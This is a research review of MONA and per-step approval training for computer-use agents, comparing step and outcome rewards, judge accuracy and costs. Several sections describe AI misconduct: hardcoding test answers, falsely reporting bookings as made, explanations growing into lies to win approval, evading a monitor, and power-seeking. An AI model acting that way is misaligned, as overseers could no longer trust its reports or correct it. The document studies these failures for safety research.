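Under per-step approval, the first action would earn 0.3. If later rewards count in full, it earns 0.3 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.0, which is the final estimate minus the initial one, because the estimates in between cancel out. It would earn the same credit if estimated progress had stayed at 0 until the last step and then jumped to 1.0. The agent receives feedback throughout the task, but its total credit for an action depends on how complete the task looks at the end. If later rewards are discounted, the estimates in between no longer cancel exactly, but the action still earns credit from later steps.

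### How step rewards compare with outcome rewards

Four of the papers compare step-level rewards with an outcome reward, starting from the same model. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. In the rows for Zheng and colleagues, "Process rewards" is a comparison agent they trained on step-by-step rewards without milestones.

| Comparison | Outcome reward | Step-level rewards |
|---|---|---|
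| Chen and colleagues, AndroidWorld | 37.0 | 40.5 |
| *ProgRM*, tasks in the WikiHow app | 58.7 | 59.3 with labels from successful attempts; 62.0 with built-in milestones |
| Zheng and colleagues, 3B model, AndroidWorld | 26.7 | 27.5 with process rewards; 31.0 with adaptive milestones |
| Zheng and colleagues, 7B model, AndroidWorld | 39.7 | 36.2 with process rewards; 44.0 with adaptive milestones |
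| Shang and colleagues, three OSWorld applications | 30.4 | 34.5 |

Step-level rewards did better in most of these comparisons, but by small margins. AndroidWorld has 116 tasks, so GUI-Shepherd's lead over the outcome-trained agent was about four tasks. The WikiHow test has 150 tasks, and ProgRM led by one task with labels from successful attempts and by five with built-in milestones.

Shang and colleagues report both a single run, in which their agent completed 40.6% of the tasks, and the average of three runs, which was 34.5%. The 6.1-point difference gives some idea of the noise, and it is larger than the agent's average lead of 4.1 points over the outcome-trained agent. They trained and tested on the same applications (a web browser, a spreadsheet program and a presentation program), so the results don't show how well the agent would handle unfamiliar software.

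The best results usually combined step scores with information about outcomes. When Zheng and colleagues used process rewards instead of outcome rewards, the results were mixed. The 7B agent scored 3.5 points lower with process rewards on AndroidWorld. On MobileMiniWob++, a test it had not trained on, it completed 58.8% of tasks with process rewards and 51.1% with outcome rewards. With process rewards, the 3B agent did about a point better on AndroidWorld and about a point worse on MobileMiniWob++.

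They also report that outcome rewards lowered the 7B agent's success rate on the hardest AndroidWorld tasks from 14.3% to 9.5%, while process rewards left it unchanged and adaptive milestones raised it to 19.0%. These percentages fit a set of 21 tasks, of which the agent would have completed three before training, two with outcome rewards and four with milestones. A set this small cannot show which reward works better on long tasks.

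None of these four comparisons tests MONA, because all the main systems use outcomes in the reward or let credit pass between steps. An additional baseline in *ProgRM*, the earlier method GUI-R1, is a little closer to MONA. It rewards an agent for matching the recorded action at each step and doesn't pass credit between steps. The agent trained with it completed 58.0% of the WikiHow tasks, one task fewer than the agent trained with an outcome reward model.

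This suggests that rewarding each step separately need not lower performance much on tasks of this kind. But the recorded actions came from successful attempts, so GUI-R1 still learned indirectly from outcomes. Imitation alone had already reached 56.0%, which left little room for either method to show an advantage. The outcome-trained agent also practised in the app, while GUI-R1 learned from a fixed set of recorded steps.

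The tasks in these experiments are short. GUI-Shepherd's agent could take at most 15 actions per attempt during training, PRO-CUA's could take 20, and Shang and colleagues' could take 30. An average workflow in OSWorld 2.0 takes more than 250. On a longer task, a single reward at the end gives the agent less information about each action, which should make step-level feedback more valuable. But an overseer also has to predict further ahead, and an approval score may miss more of what matters. The experiments can't show which effect is larger.

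The advantage of step-level rewards in these papers may also depend on scale. The agents trained with RL had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and some experiments used very few attempts. Chen and colleagues collected eight attempts in each round of training, one for each of eight tasks. An agent learns little from outcome rewards when most attempts fail and there are few successes to compare them with. A large developer can run far more attempts with a stronger model, so the advantage could shrink or disappear.

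The evidence is therefore better on whether approval can teach a computer-use agent than on how much performance is lost by not rewarding outcomes. PRO-CUA raised its 4B agent's success rate on WebVoyager from 27.5% to 42.4%, with no demonstrations from a stronger agent and no outcome reward in the update. At least for short web tasks, that answers Daniel Kokotajlo's worry that the agent would learn to please its judges without getting anything done. An agent trained on outcomes from the same starting point might have done worse, reaching 35%, or better, reaching 55%.

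### Whether anyone measured reward hacking

The researchers did not count reward hacks in any of the main comparisons. They measured how many tasks the agents completed and, in several papers, how often the judge agreed with people. Zheng and colleagues warn that process rewards are prone to hacking, because an agent can exploit a judge's biases without making real progress. They cite earlier work for this claim and give the risk as a reason to use milestones.

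*ProgRM* comes closest to reporting reward hacking. Some tasks asked the agent to give an article a thumbs-up, and after RL it sometimes gave a thumbs-down instead. Both the outcome reward model and the version of ProgRM trained on successful attempts gave high scores to some of these mistakes, which may have encouraged the agent to make them. The outcome reward model accepted failures as successes in 22% of all test cases, compared with about 7% for that version of ProgRM.

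This failure takes only one click, so confining credit to the step wouldn't prevent it.

We can't tell from the success rates whether the agents learned any multi-step hacks. In AndroidWorld, a program checks whether the agent completed the task, so an agent that passed the check without doing the task would count as successful. PRO-CUA's evaluation is more likely to catch this because GPT-5 reviews the whole attempt, but it was used to judge whether the agent had succeeded, not to look for misconduct.

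PRO-CUA's agents still failed more than half of the tasks on every benchmark, and many of those tasks need fewer than 20 actions. Agents this weak may also have had little opportunity to hack, like the briefly trained agents in Heath's experiments.

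## What the agent and the overseer must be able to do, and what oversight costs

PRO-CUA's 4-billion-parameter agent could already complete more than a quarter of its WebVoyager tasks before the judge had scored anything. Per-step approval depends on this kind of initial ability, because an overseer can only choose among the steps the agent proposes.

### What the agent needs at the start

Suppose an agent proposes eight actions for each screen, and each has a 25% chance of being good. About 90% of the time, the eight will include both good and bad actions, so the overseer's marks will differ and the agent will learn something. If each action has only a 1% chance of being good, all eight will be bad about 92% of the time. A perfect overseer would then reject them all, and the agent would learn nothing from that screen.

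A good action has more effect on training when it is rare. If the overseer approves one action out of eight, that action scores 0.875 above the average. If it approves seven, each scores only 0.125 above. He and colleagues point out that this concentrates PRO-CUA's training on the screens where the agent struggles.

The agent must also be able to read the screen. In WebSTAR, He and colleagues froze the part of the model that processes images and trained only the language part, so the agents' ability to read the screen came almost entirely from the base model. PRO-CUA's agent sees only the latest screenshot and a written record of its own thoughts and actions. If it doesn't write down a restaurant's opening hours when it sees them, it can't consult them two pages later.

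An agent has to practise on its own to learn to recover from mistakes. Recordings of experts rarely show the pages that a weaker agent strays onto, which is one reason PRO-CUA collects its screens from the agent's own attempts. Its filter partly undermines this by discarding attempts that never reached an answer, including some in which the agent was stuck and most needed to learn a way out.

### Starting from a model that has learned from outcomes

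An agent's starting competence can come from imitating text and recordings of people at work, or from earlier reinforcement learning on outcomes, and it is often hard to tell how much came from each. WebSTAR's agents imitate OpenAI's computer-use model, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning on rewards it hasn't described. PRO-CUA starts from Qwen models already trained to follow instructions and doesn't compare them with less-trained ones.

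Approval training doesn't remove habits that never come up during it. Suppose earlier outcome training taught an agent to open strangers' reservations whenever a restaurant is full. If full restaurants appear during approval training, the overseer scores that step low and the habit fades, much as the established hack did in Camera Dropbox. If every restaurant in training has free tables, the agent keeps the habit, and nobody sees it until a user asks for a table at a full restaurant.

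Approval can still be worthwhile for such a model, because it probably can't carry out the worst schemes yet. Outcome training on short problems with known answers might teach a model to write code that lists the expected answers, but gives it little practice at manipulating websites over hundreds of steps. The agent would get that practice on long computer tasks, where approval would replace outcomes.

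The phrase "approval-only training" means little unless the developer states which stages of training it covers. A developer who first trained the agent on outcomes in long computer tasks and added approval only at the end would be relying on the approval stage to find and remove whatever the agent had learned from the outcome training.

### How errors add up

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any error makes the task fail, it completes about 82% of 20-step tasks (0.99²⁰) but only about 13% of 200-step tasks (0.99²⁰⁰). To complete half of the 200-step tasks, it would have to get about 99.65% of its steps right.

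Most wrong clicks don't make the task fail, though. In Rohin Shah's restaurant example, the agent clicks "Menu" by mistake, goes back, and clicks "Book". If it makes this mistake 30% of the times it is on the home page, it will waste less than one action per booking on average, and will make the mistake five times in a row in only about one booking in 400.

Recovery matters even more on long tasks. If the agent still gets 1% of its steps wrong but recovers from nine errors in ten, only 0.1% of its steps make the task fail. Its success rate on 200-step tasks then rises from 13% to 82%, though it takes a few extra actions.

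These calculations treat errors as independent, but an agent that misreads a page once will often misread it again. One of WebSTAR's 7-billion-parameter agents completed 43.3% of WebVoyager tasks on a single attempt, and 64.2% at least once in four attempts. If it had a 43.3% chance on every task, it would have completed about 90% of them at least once in four independent attempts. Many of its failures must have come from tasks it could hardly do at all, where trying again doesn't help much.

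Shah's argument partly accounts for this, because an overseer who sees the history is unlikely to approve the same wrong click twice. But somebody has to notice the error first. An agent that books a table for Saturday instead of Friday won't correct the booking if the confirmation page looks right to both the agent and the overseer.

Some errors can't be undone. A commenter under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues suggested letting the overseer see the result of an action and reverse it if it was a mistake. A developer could do that in training by restoring a saved copy of the computer, but that wouldn't recall an email the agent had sent. PRO-CUA avoids the problem during its updates because the judge scores proposed actions that the agent never carries out, so the agent can learn not to press a dangerous button without ever pressing it.

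### How accurate the overseer must be

Suppose a quarter of the actions that an agent proposes are good. The overseer approves 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, so its average approval is

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.375

On average, a good action scores 0.9 − 0.375 = 0.525 above this, and a bad one scores 0.175 below it. With a perfect overseer, the figures would be 0.75 above and 0.25 below. The flawed overseer pushes the agent in the same direction, but less strongly.

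The strength of the push depends on the gap between the approval rates for good and bad actions, which is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 here. An overseer that approved 90% of good actions and 90% of bad ones would teach the agent nothing. If the errors are random, more judgements can make up for a small gap. As a rule of thumb, halving the gap means the overseer must judge about four times as many steps.

More judgements don't help if the overseer keeps making the same mistake. Suppose one proposed action in twenty is a click on a sponsored link that looks like the restaurant's "Book" button. The overseer approves this click 95% of the time and other bad actions just under 15% of the time. It still approves 20% of bad actions overall, and its average approval is still 0.375. But the sponsored link scores 0.575 above the average, while the correct click scores 0.525 above it. The agent will learn to click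 the sponsored link, and more training will make it do so more reliably.

Judges with the same overall accuracy can therefore train good or bad agents, although PRO-CUA's two judges happened to train equally good ones.

### How well models judge steps

*CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) tests how well models judge 346 steps that people labelled good or bad, taken from desktop tasks that seven agents had attempted. The team chose good steps that help a lot but aren't obvious, and bad steps that do serious damage but look reasonable. The seven models judged between 52% and 68% of the steps correctly. Always answering "good" would have been right 53% of the time.

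In October 2026, Shang and colleagues reported results for newer models on the same steps. The table shows how often each judge approved the good and bad steps, and the gap between the two rates in percentage points. Some judges saw the attempt only up to the step being judged, as MONA requires, and others also saw what happened later.

| Judge | What it saw | Good steps approved | Bad steps approved | Gap |
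|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Attempt so far | 53.8% | 50.0% | 3.8 |
| GLM-4.5V | Attempt so far | 89.0% | 55.5% | 33.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Attempt so far | 95.1% | 63.4% | 31.7 |
| GPT-5 | Attempt so far | 92.3% | 38.4% | 53.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Whole attempt | 69.8% | 28.0% | 41.8 |
| GPT-5 | Whole attempt | 64.8% | 14.0% | 50.8 |
| Shang and colleagues' system | Whole attempt, divided into subgoals | 87.8% | 26.1% | 61.7 |

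Both models were more lenient when they judged without hindsight. The gap was also about 10 points smaller for Qwen3.6-27B, but slightly larger for GPT-5. The judges' instructions differed in other ways too, so hindsight may not be the only cause of these differences. Still, the results suggest that a strong judge may do nearly as well without knowing what happened next.

GPT-5's gap of 54 points is large enough to be useful for training. By the rule of thumb, GPT-5 would need about 1.7 times as many judgements as the overseer in the worked example, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B would need more than 300 times as many. These steps are unusually hard, so a judge should do better on ordinary ones. This may be why PRO-CUA's agent could learn from a judge with only 4 billion parameters.

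Most steps in real attempts are neither deceptive nor critical. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label every step of attempts at 278 tasks across 177 applications, giving 5,634 labels. Only about 500 of the steps were errors. The best judge in the paper found 43% of these errors, and fewer than half of the steps it flagged were errors. A later system by Shang and colleagues found 57%, but only 31% of the steps it flagged were errors. Both systems had access to the later steps.

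These attempts were also hard to judge, because Wan and colleagues kept those whose screenshots didn't clearly show whether the agent had succeeded. Even a human expert who judged whole attempts missed about 16% of the successes, and about 20% of the attempts the expert accepted had failed.

WebSTAR, by He and colleagues, checks o4-mini's scores on more typical steps by comparing them with hand labels for 100 steps chosen at random. The model approved 36 of the 52 good steps and 11 of the 48 bad ones, a gap of about 46 percentage points. Most of the disagreements were over steps that explored the website without being wrong, which o4-mini tended to score low. An agent trained on such scores might learn to explore too little, which would hurt its performance on sites where it has to look around.

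o4-mini was also consistent. When He and colleagues had it score the same 230 steps five times each, the scores for a step varied by less than a point out of 10 on average. A judge that disagrees with people about a quarter of the time, but seldom with itself, is making mistakes that won't go away if the developer asks it again.

Combining different judges can help more. The Youtu-Agent Team accepted a verdict only when three combinations of model and instructions agreed. These verdicts were right for 82% of the steps judged good and 85% of those judged bad. But the three agreed on only about 45% of the steps, and the team hasn't tested the method in training. A developer might send the disputed steps to people, which would be practical for a few thousand steps but not for billions.

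*CUARewardBench* is also relevant to one of MONA's main assumptions, that single actions are easier to evaluate than long attempts. GLM-4.5V judged up to 82% of whole attempts correctly but only 68% of single steps. This is only weak evidence against the assumption, because the team picked especially deceptive steps and the agents weren't trying to fool a judge, while Farquhar and colleagues were more concerned with agents that learn to do so. Still, for the agents and judges of 2025, whole attempts seem to have been easier to evaluate than single steps.

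The labels in *CUARewardBench* also measure something narrower than approval. A step counts as good if it makes success more likely, so opening a stranger's reservation could qualify. A judge with a perfect score on this test might still approve steps that a careful person would refuse.

### Why not let the overseer act?

If a model can judge every step of a restaurant booking, it could perhaps make the booking itself. The commenter who suggested reversing mistakes also asked why the overseer shouldn't choose the actions itself. Shah answered that if asking a language model to choose actions were enough, someone would already have released such a product.

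Training is useful when judging a step is easier than thinking of it. An overseer may recognise that a search box is quicker than scrolling through forty restaurants, even if it would have scrolled itself. The commenter thought an agent trained on approval might copy what the overseer would have done, learn actions that look impressive but don't help, or find useful actions the overseer wouldn't have thought of.

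A member of the MONA team replied that the experiments looked like the last of these. In Loan Applications, the agent started out identical to the model that rated its summaries, and training still made it better at the task. But the agent was also rewarded for reaching the recorded loan decision. In Test-driven Development, only the agent was told to program badly, which gave the overseer an advantage.

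Even an overseer that could do the whole task itself might be worth using to train a smaller agent, because the developer would pay to run the overseer only during training instead of every time a user needs the task done.

### Tokens and working years

Kokotajlo's sketch involves a trillion actions and 10,000 tokens of deliberation about each, or 10¹⁶ tokens of deliberation in total. Each action would take about ten tokens, so the judges would write about a thousand times as much as the agent. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the deliberation would cost $10 billion.

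Shah's steps of 100 actions would require ten billion judgements and 10¹⁴ tokens, which would cost $100 million at the same price. This assumes that 10,000 tokens per judgement are still enough when the judge has 100 actions to consider. The judge also has to read the screenshots, and Wan and colleagues found that adding more screenshots from the same attempt made a judge less accurate, even when the decisive one was always included. Their system therefore looks at no more than two at a time and keeps the rest as written notes.

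People would need far longer. At 30 seconds per step, checking ten billion steps would take 83 million hours, or about 42,000 working years of 2,000 hours each. Auditing one step in 1,000 would take about 42 working years, so a team of 42 people could do it in a year. But 30 seconds is very little time to check a hundred actions. At five minutes per step, the audit would take more than 400 working years.

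A trillion actions was a guess about the training of a very capable agent, and current experiments are much smaller. PRO-CUA ran ten rounds of 256 tasks, with at most 20 actions per attempt, so it collected at most 51,200 screens. If the agent proposed eight actions for each screen, the judge gave at most about 410,000 marks. People could have given that many in less than two person-years of work, even at 30 seconds each. A developer could therefore repeat an experiment of this size with human overseers to see whether the agent learns anything different from what it learns with a model judge.

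### Spreading human labels with learned judges

For larger runs, a developer can train a judge on a sample of human labels and use it to score the rest. GUI-Shepherd's judge learned from 52,000 human labels, which would take about 430 hours to produce at 30 seconds each. A run of ten billion steps would have only one of those labels for about every 190,000 steps.

Wan and colleagues used even less human labour. They tuned the instructions for a large model on about 20 attempts that a person had scored in detail, along with progress descriptions written by another model. They then had large models follow these instructions to label attempts at more than 10,000 tasks, and trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the labels. The trained model is hundreds of times cheaper to run than a closed-source large model, according to the paper, but it judges steps less well. It scored 38.0 on the measure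 that combines errors found with false alarms, compared with 45.7 for the best system built from large models.

WebSTAR trained StepRM, a 7-billion-parameter judge, without human labels by teaching it to reproduce o4-mini's scores on 200,000 steps. WebSTAR then used StepRM and o4-mini separately to select steps for a new agent to imitate. With a 32-billion-parameter agent, the cheaper StepRM did just as well as o4-mini, with a success rate on WebVoyager of 45.7% compared with 45.4%, and 33.4% without any selection. With a 7-billion-parameter agent, StepRM did worse, at 35.4% compared with 38.4%, and 27.0% without any selection.

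A judge trained this way also inherits its teacher's biases, such as o4-mini's tendency to undervalue exploration. Human audits can find such errors, and they work well for common ones. Suppose a judge wrongly approves a harmful kind of step that comes up once in every million. In ten billion steps, the agent would be rewarded for it 10,000 times, while an audit of one step in 1,000 would include about ten examples. An alert auditor may see a pattern in ten examples, but only if they recognise the harm. Developers could do better by auditing more of the steps that could cause serious damage, such as payments and deletions, and fewer of the clicks that open a menu.

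### Whether steps are easier to learn from

The usual argument for collecting all these judgements is that a single score at the end of a long task gives the agent very little information. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, showed that this disadvantage can be smaller than it seems. They studied learning from a fixed collection of attempts, where the learner sees either the reward for each step or only the total.

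Their method finds rewards for the individual steps that add up as closely as possible to the observed totals, somewhat like solving simultaneous equations. It then trains on those step rewards.

Whether this works depends on how well the collection covers what the new agent will do. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two equally likely choices at each. Any particular sequence of choices appears in only about one attempt in a million, but any single choice appears in half of them. People had assumed that learning from totals required coverage of whole sequences. Jia and colleagues proved that coverage of the single choices is enough. The error in estimating an agent's total reward is then at most proportional to

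H^(3/2) × √(C / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of attempts, and C measures how much more often the new agent makes a given choice than the collected attempts do. The bound also grows slowly with the number of reward functions the learner must consider.

They conclude that outcome feedback is statistically no harder to learn from than step feedback, up to factors that grow as a power of H, the number of steps. Those factors can be large. Going from 20 steps to 200 takes 1,000 times as many attempts to keep the bound the same. The bound is a worst case, so real tasks may need far fewer.

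The coverage assumption is also harder to meet in computer use. If an agent's choice depends on everything it has done so far, each history counts as a different situation, and covering single choices becomes as hard as covering whole sequences. The result is more useful if the value of a click depends mainly on the current page.

Other theoretical work finds cases where step feedback has a clear advantage. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds a fundamental gap between the two kinds of feedback for agents that have to explore for themselves. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) constructs a simple problem in which one of two actions is slightly better at each step, but the learner sees only a random pass or fail for the whole attempt. With 20 steps, changing one action changes the chance of passing the attempt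 by only a twentieth as much as it would change the chance of passing that step if each step were graded separately. The learner therefore needs roughly 400 times as many attempts to detect the difference as it would with separate grades.

All of this work assumes that the step rewards are correct and that the learner maximises their total. But an overseer's approval is a forecast that may be wrong, and MONA deliberately doesn't maximise the total. A developer can use the theory to work out how much information the extra judgements could provide, but not whether an agent trained on approval will be as capable as one trained on outcomes. Jia and colleagues suspect that any advantage of step feedback in experiments comes from the limits of current algorithms. If they are right, better algorithms would weaken the commercial case for judging steps rather than outcomes.

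### Why developers haven't adopted it

When Kokotajlo asked why companies weren't already using per-step approval, Shah replied that reward hacking was still rare. He added that no AI company was close to being so competent that he couldn't suggest improvements, even if its only aim was more capable models, so a good method could go unused.

That is a fair answer, although Shah relied on the opposite reasoning when he said that someone would already have released a product if language models could just choose the actions. The two cases differ because anyone with access to a model can ask it to choose actions, whereas testing MONA properly takes a large training run and a comparison with ordinary RL. Even the MONA team, which tried more realistic tasks at the start of the project, found it very hard to get ordinary RL to work on language models over several steps. The team expected this to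 be easier by 2025, but its core members had moved on to other work.

Competition gives companies a more direct reason to prefer training on outcomes. Customers and benchmarks compare agents by how many tasks they complete, which is what outcome training optimises. MONA often earns less measurable reward than ordinary RL, so a company that adopted it would have to accept a lower score than competitors that did not, to avoid hacks that its own tests might never reveal.

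Cost also favors judging outcomes over judging steps. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes that step judges usually have to run once for every step, so their cost grows with the length of the task. An outcome judge gives one verdict per attempt.

Outcome checks also take work. Wan and colleagues describe how a hand-written checker needs its own code for each application and can break when the application changes. On live websites, the right answer may change too. A company can instead have a model judge the finished attempt, which still avoids judging every step. In their experiments, agents trained with rewards from SeekJudge, a judge model, completed on average 3.3 percentage points more of the test tasks than agents trained with hand-written checks. SeekJudge scores each step, but by default it averages those scores into a single reward for the whole attempt.

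A step judge's one commercial advantage is that a developer can reuse it. The same judge can assess whether a click on a booking page makes sense for a restaurant, a hotel or a dentist, so the developer doesn't need a new checker for each. If tasks become so long that few attempts succeed, this advantage could make step judgements worth their cost. But a company that adopts them only for efficiency has no reason to stop rewards from passing back to earlier steps, and it has a strong reason to add the outcome reward, as Shang and colleagues did.

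Reward hacking may eventually make companies more willing to pay for oversight, now that METR has found a frontier model cheating often enough to make its abilities hard to measure. A company loses money if its agent fakes results and customers notice. It has much less commercial reason to pay for protection against hacks that customers can't detect, which are the ones MONA was designed to prevent.

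## How approval-trained agents can still go wrong

MONA does not prevent reward hacks that fit within a single step. An agent rewarded for per-step approval has an incentive to make the current step look as good as possible, and it can do that without doing useful work.

### Steps that only look good

In Test-driven Development, for example, the agent sometimes listed the expected answers in one big if-else statement. Farquhar and colleagues removed the incentive to do this by penalising long code.

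That penalty lowers the trick's score but doesn't rule it out. Suppose an honest program passes nine of ten tests and loses 0.2 for its length, so it scores 0.7. The if-else version passes all ten but loses 0.6, so it scores 0.4, and training reinforces the honest program. If the agent finds a compact way to store the ten answers and loses only 0.2, it scores 0.8, and training reinforces the trick. Outcome training has the same problem, because it also rewards code for passing tests that the agent can see. Scoring the code on hidden tests would help under either method.

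The overseer also rates the agent's report to the user, since that is a step too. Suppose the agent presses a button that only adds the user to a restaurant's waiting list, and the page then shows "Thank you, we hope to see you soon". The agent can report that it has booked the table or that it isn't sure. An overseer who mistakes the page for a confirmation might give the confident report 0.9 and the doubtful one 0.5, so the agent learns to claim success. Outcome training avoids this if the checker looks at the restaurant's records, because both reports get 0 when there is no reservation. If the checker is a model that relies on the agent's report, outcome training has the same weakness.

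Chatbots show a similar failure called *sycophancy*, in which a model tells users what they probably want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues cite it as a problem MONA can't solve. They discuss a remedy that Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025, in which overseers see the simulated result of a model's answer before rating it. An overseer who saw the user arrive on Friday and find no table would give the confident report a lower rating. But this makes the score depend on later events again, and multi-step hacking returned in the loan task when a frozen model's decisions determined the approval. Farquhar and colleagues would rather have overseers keep predicting results when they give approval, and find other ways to help them judge single steps.

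Developers currently deal with most reward hacking by *patching*: they notice bad behaviour and change the reward so that it no longer reinforces that behaviour. According to Farquhar and colleagues, this works only if somebody can tell that the behaviour is bad, find a fix that doesn't break the agent, and replace the agent before it does serious damage. A hack within one step should be easier to notice than one spread over fifty steps. But a developer who searches for false reports with the same judge model that approved them in training will probably miss them again.

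### Pleasing the judge and doing nothing else

Kokotajlo worried that training would "basically hack the judges," which is an extreme version of this failure. Shah, assuming a fairly weak, subhuman system, replied that an overseer's ordinary mistakes would make the agent inefficient but not useless. He also didn't see why such a system would hack its judge.

PRO-CUA supports Shah on ordinary mistakes, because its agent got better at using live websites while learning from a judge no larger than itself.

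His other point is that a more capable agent is more likely to find worthless steps that the judge approves. Suppose the judge wrongly gives full marks to one kind of worthless step in a hundred. An agent that tries eight different kinds has about an 8% chance of finding one the judge wrongly approves (1 − 0.99⁸). An agent that can think of 500 kinds has a chance of more than 99%, and training will then reinforce the kind it finds.

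By 2026, the most capable agents no longer fit Shah's description. In the Hugging Face incident, agents spent days trying to get a scorer to accept their cheats. An overseer that approves steps is also a scorer, and agents this capable could presumably look for bad steps it would mistakenly approve.

Judges have improved as well. Kokotajlo suggested using copies of the agent as judges and giving them longer to think, so that the judges would improve whenever the agent did. But even GPT-5, judging without hindsight, approved 38% of the bad steps in *CUARewardBench*, and the agents that took those steps weren't trying to fool it. None of the experiments so far has trained a frontier agent on per-step approval alone, so Shah's reply is well supported for weak agents on short tasks but untested for strong ones.

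Even a strong agent seems more likely to work well where the overseer can check and bluff where the overseer can't than to accomplish nothing, because its developer would notice if it never booked a table. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) makes a related point about ideas that sound convincing but are bad. If they fail quickly, the problem is obvious, but if they take a long time to fail, approval training can look much better than it is.

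A missing reservation is discovered quickly, but a mistake in a summary of forty supplier contracts might not surface for a year. Outcome training has this problem too, because a developer can't wait a year to give the reward. The developer has to rely on an earlier check, which the agent can learn to fool, and ordinary RL lets it spread the deception over many steps.

### Explanations that turn into persuasion

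An agent that explains its steps to the overseer has a reason to be persuasive. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes expects explanations to start out clear, gradually become more elaborate, and then turn into subtle manipulation, or outright disinformation where the auditors can't check the agent's claims.

This can happen without the agent intending to deceive. Suppose the restaurant's website requires a deposit, and the agent has to justify paying it. The table gives the average approval for three explanations, with and without the overseer being able to look up what the user has agreed to.

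| Explanation for paying the deposit | Overseer can't check | Overseer can check |
|---|---|---|
| The site requires it | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The site requires it, and the page says it is refundable | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Both of the above, plus a false claim that the user agreed to deposits last month | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If the agent tries each explanation equally often, the average score in the middle column is 0.8. Only the false claim scores higher, so training makes the agent lie more. When the overseer can check, the average falls to 0.53, and the accurate explanation with the refund terms gains the most.

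Hubinger notes that approval training directly rewards a model for fooling its human overseer. He adds that this could make the model more likely to hide facts from the overseer, or to obscure its internal workings if the overseer inspects those too. But in the scheme he analyses, the overseer judges with the help of a copy of the model, so the same training could also make that copy more informative.

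In the loan experiments, an agent trained with ordinary RL learned to get past a monitor, and one trained myopically learned to sway a frozen model through the tone of a single summary. But the frozen model was deciding on loans, not judging whether the summary was honest, so an overseer looking for slanted language might have been harder to sway.

Neither experiment tested human overseers. Farquhar and colleagues cite earlier work on human overseers, including a 2024 paper by Wen and colleagues titled "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The developers of the computer-use agents trained on step scores didn't measure how often their agents misled a judge.

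Holden Karnofsky, whose version of process-based supervision Byrnes was discussing, accepted that training would make proposed steps look better than they are, but argued that this isn't the kind of tendency that leads an AI to escape human control. Byrnes tentatively agreed, and thought manipulating auditors for a high score was "much less bad" than manipulating them into helping the AI escape. But he worried that an agent that practises manipulating its auditors might learn to manipulate people in other ways.

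The comparison with outcome training depends on whom the agent persuades. If a program checks the reservation and nobody reads the explanations, outcome training gives the agent no reason to mislead an overseer. But it rewards the agent for misleading anyone else who can help it succeed, such as a restaurant manager who could give it another customer's table. Per-step approval rewards the agent based on the overseer's opinion of the message when the agent writes it, so the agent gets no credit if the manager later gives in.

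A developer could hide the explanation and have the overseer judge only the action, but the overseer would lose useful information. Hubinger mentions a stricter method that scores the agent's answer by how close it is to what the overseer would have done before seeing it. The agent can't influence a choice made before the overseer sees its answer, but this method comes close to imitation, and the agent gets no credit for a better idea.

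Adding a lie detector to the reward is riskier. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to breeding antibiotic-resistant bacteria, because the behavior the monitor misses survives. MONA doesn't prevent this if the agent can fit the lie into one explanation.

### Ngo's objections to myopic training

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training makes the overseer's job much harder without clearly making the agent safer. If an agent sends an email, an overseer using ordinary RL can wait for the reply before rewarding the agent, while an overseer giving approval has to predict whether the email will work.

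Ngo supported the claim about safety with a piece of algebra. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in state s. A developer can convert it into an ordinary reward

R = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest M available in the next state)

An agent that maximises the sum of these rewards, discounted by γ, will choose exactly the actions with the highest approval. The scores from the restaurant booking show why, with γ = 1:

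| Action | Approval | Highest approval on the next page | Converted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click "Menu" | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| Go back | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Click "Book" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Fill in the form | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Confirm | 1.0 | none | 1.0 |

The direct route adds up to 0 − 0.1 + 1.0 = 0.9. The detour through "Menu" adds up to −0.7 − 0.1 + 0 − 0.1 + 1.0 = 0.1. These totals equal the approval for opening with "Book" and "Menu" respectively, so ordinary RL and myopic training would teach the same behaviour.

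Ngo concluded that a short optimisation horizon doesn't by itself prevent dangerous long-term behaviour. The overseer's approval depends on the distant effects of the agent's actions, so an agent that can work out those effects will do well whether it is trained on approval or on outcomes. Training with a short horizon can therefore produce an agent that thinks far ahead.

Shah, who later worked on MONA, agreed with that conclusion but defended myopic training for a different reason. He thought a small error in a reward function could make a catastrophic plan score highest, while a small error in approval probably wouldn't. His example was a game-playing agent that drove its boat in circles because its reward was badly chosen. A person approving each manoeuvre wouldn't have approved the circling.

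He also saw no reason to convert approval into a reward. The overseer has already worked out which actions deserve credit, and the conversion makes the agent work it out again. The table supports him, since few people would think to give "Fill in the form" a reward of −0.1. Developers do write rewards such as 1 for a completed booking, but these also reward the agent for cancelling a stranger's reservation to get one.

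Another commenter thought Ngo's algebra proved too much, because approval scores drawn at random also have an equivalent reward function, yet nobody would expect an agent trained on them to seek power. Ngo limited the equivalence to agents that can't influence their training. If an agent can raise some of its scores by tampering, ordinary RL gives it a reason to seek out situations where it can tamper, and myopic training mostly doesn't.

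Ngo also raised an objection that applies when the overseer is good enough to train a very capable agent. Suppose the overseer approves of whatever it expects to produce the most berries. If seizing power would produce more berries, the overseer will approve of seizing power. Shah answered that an overseer who saw the agent trying to take over the world to get more berries would disapprove.

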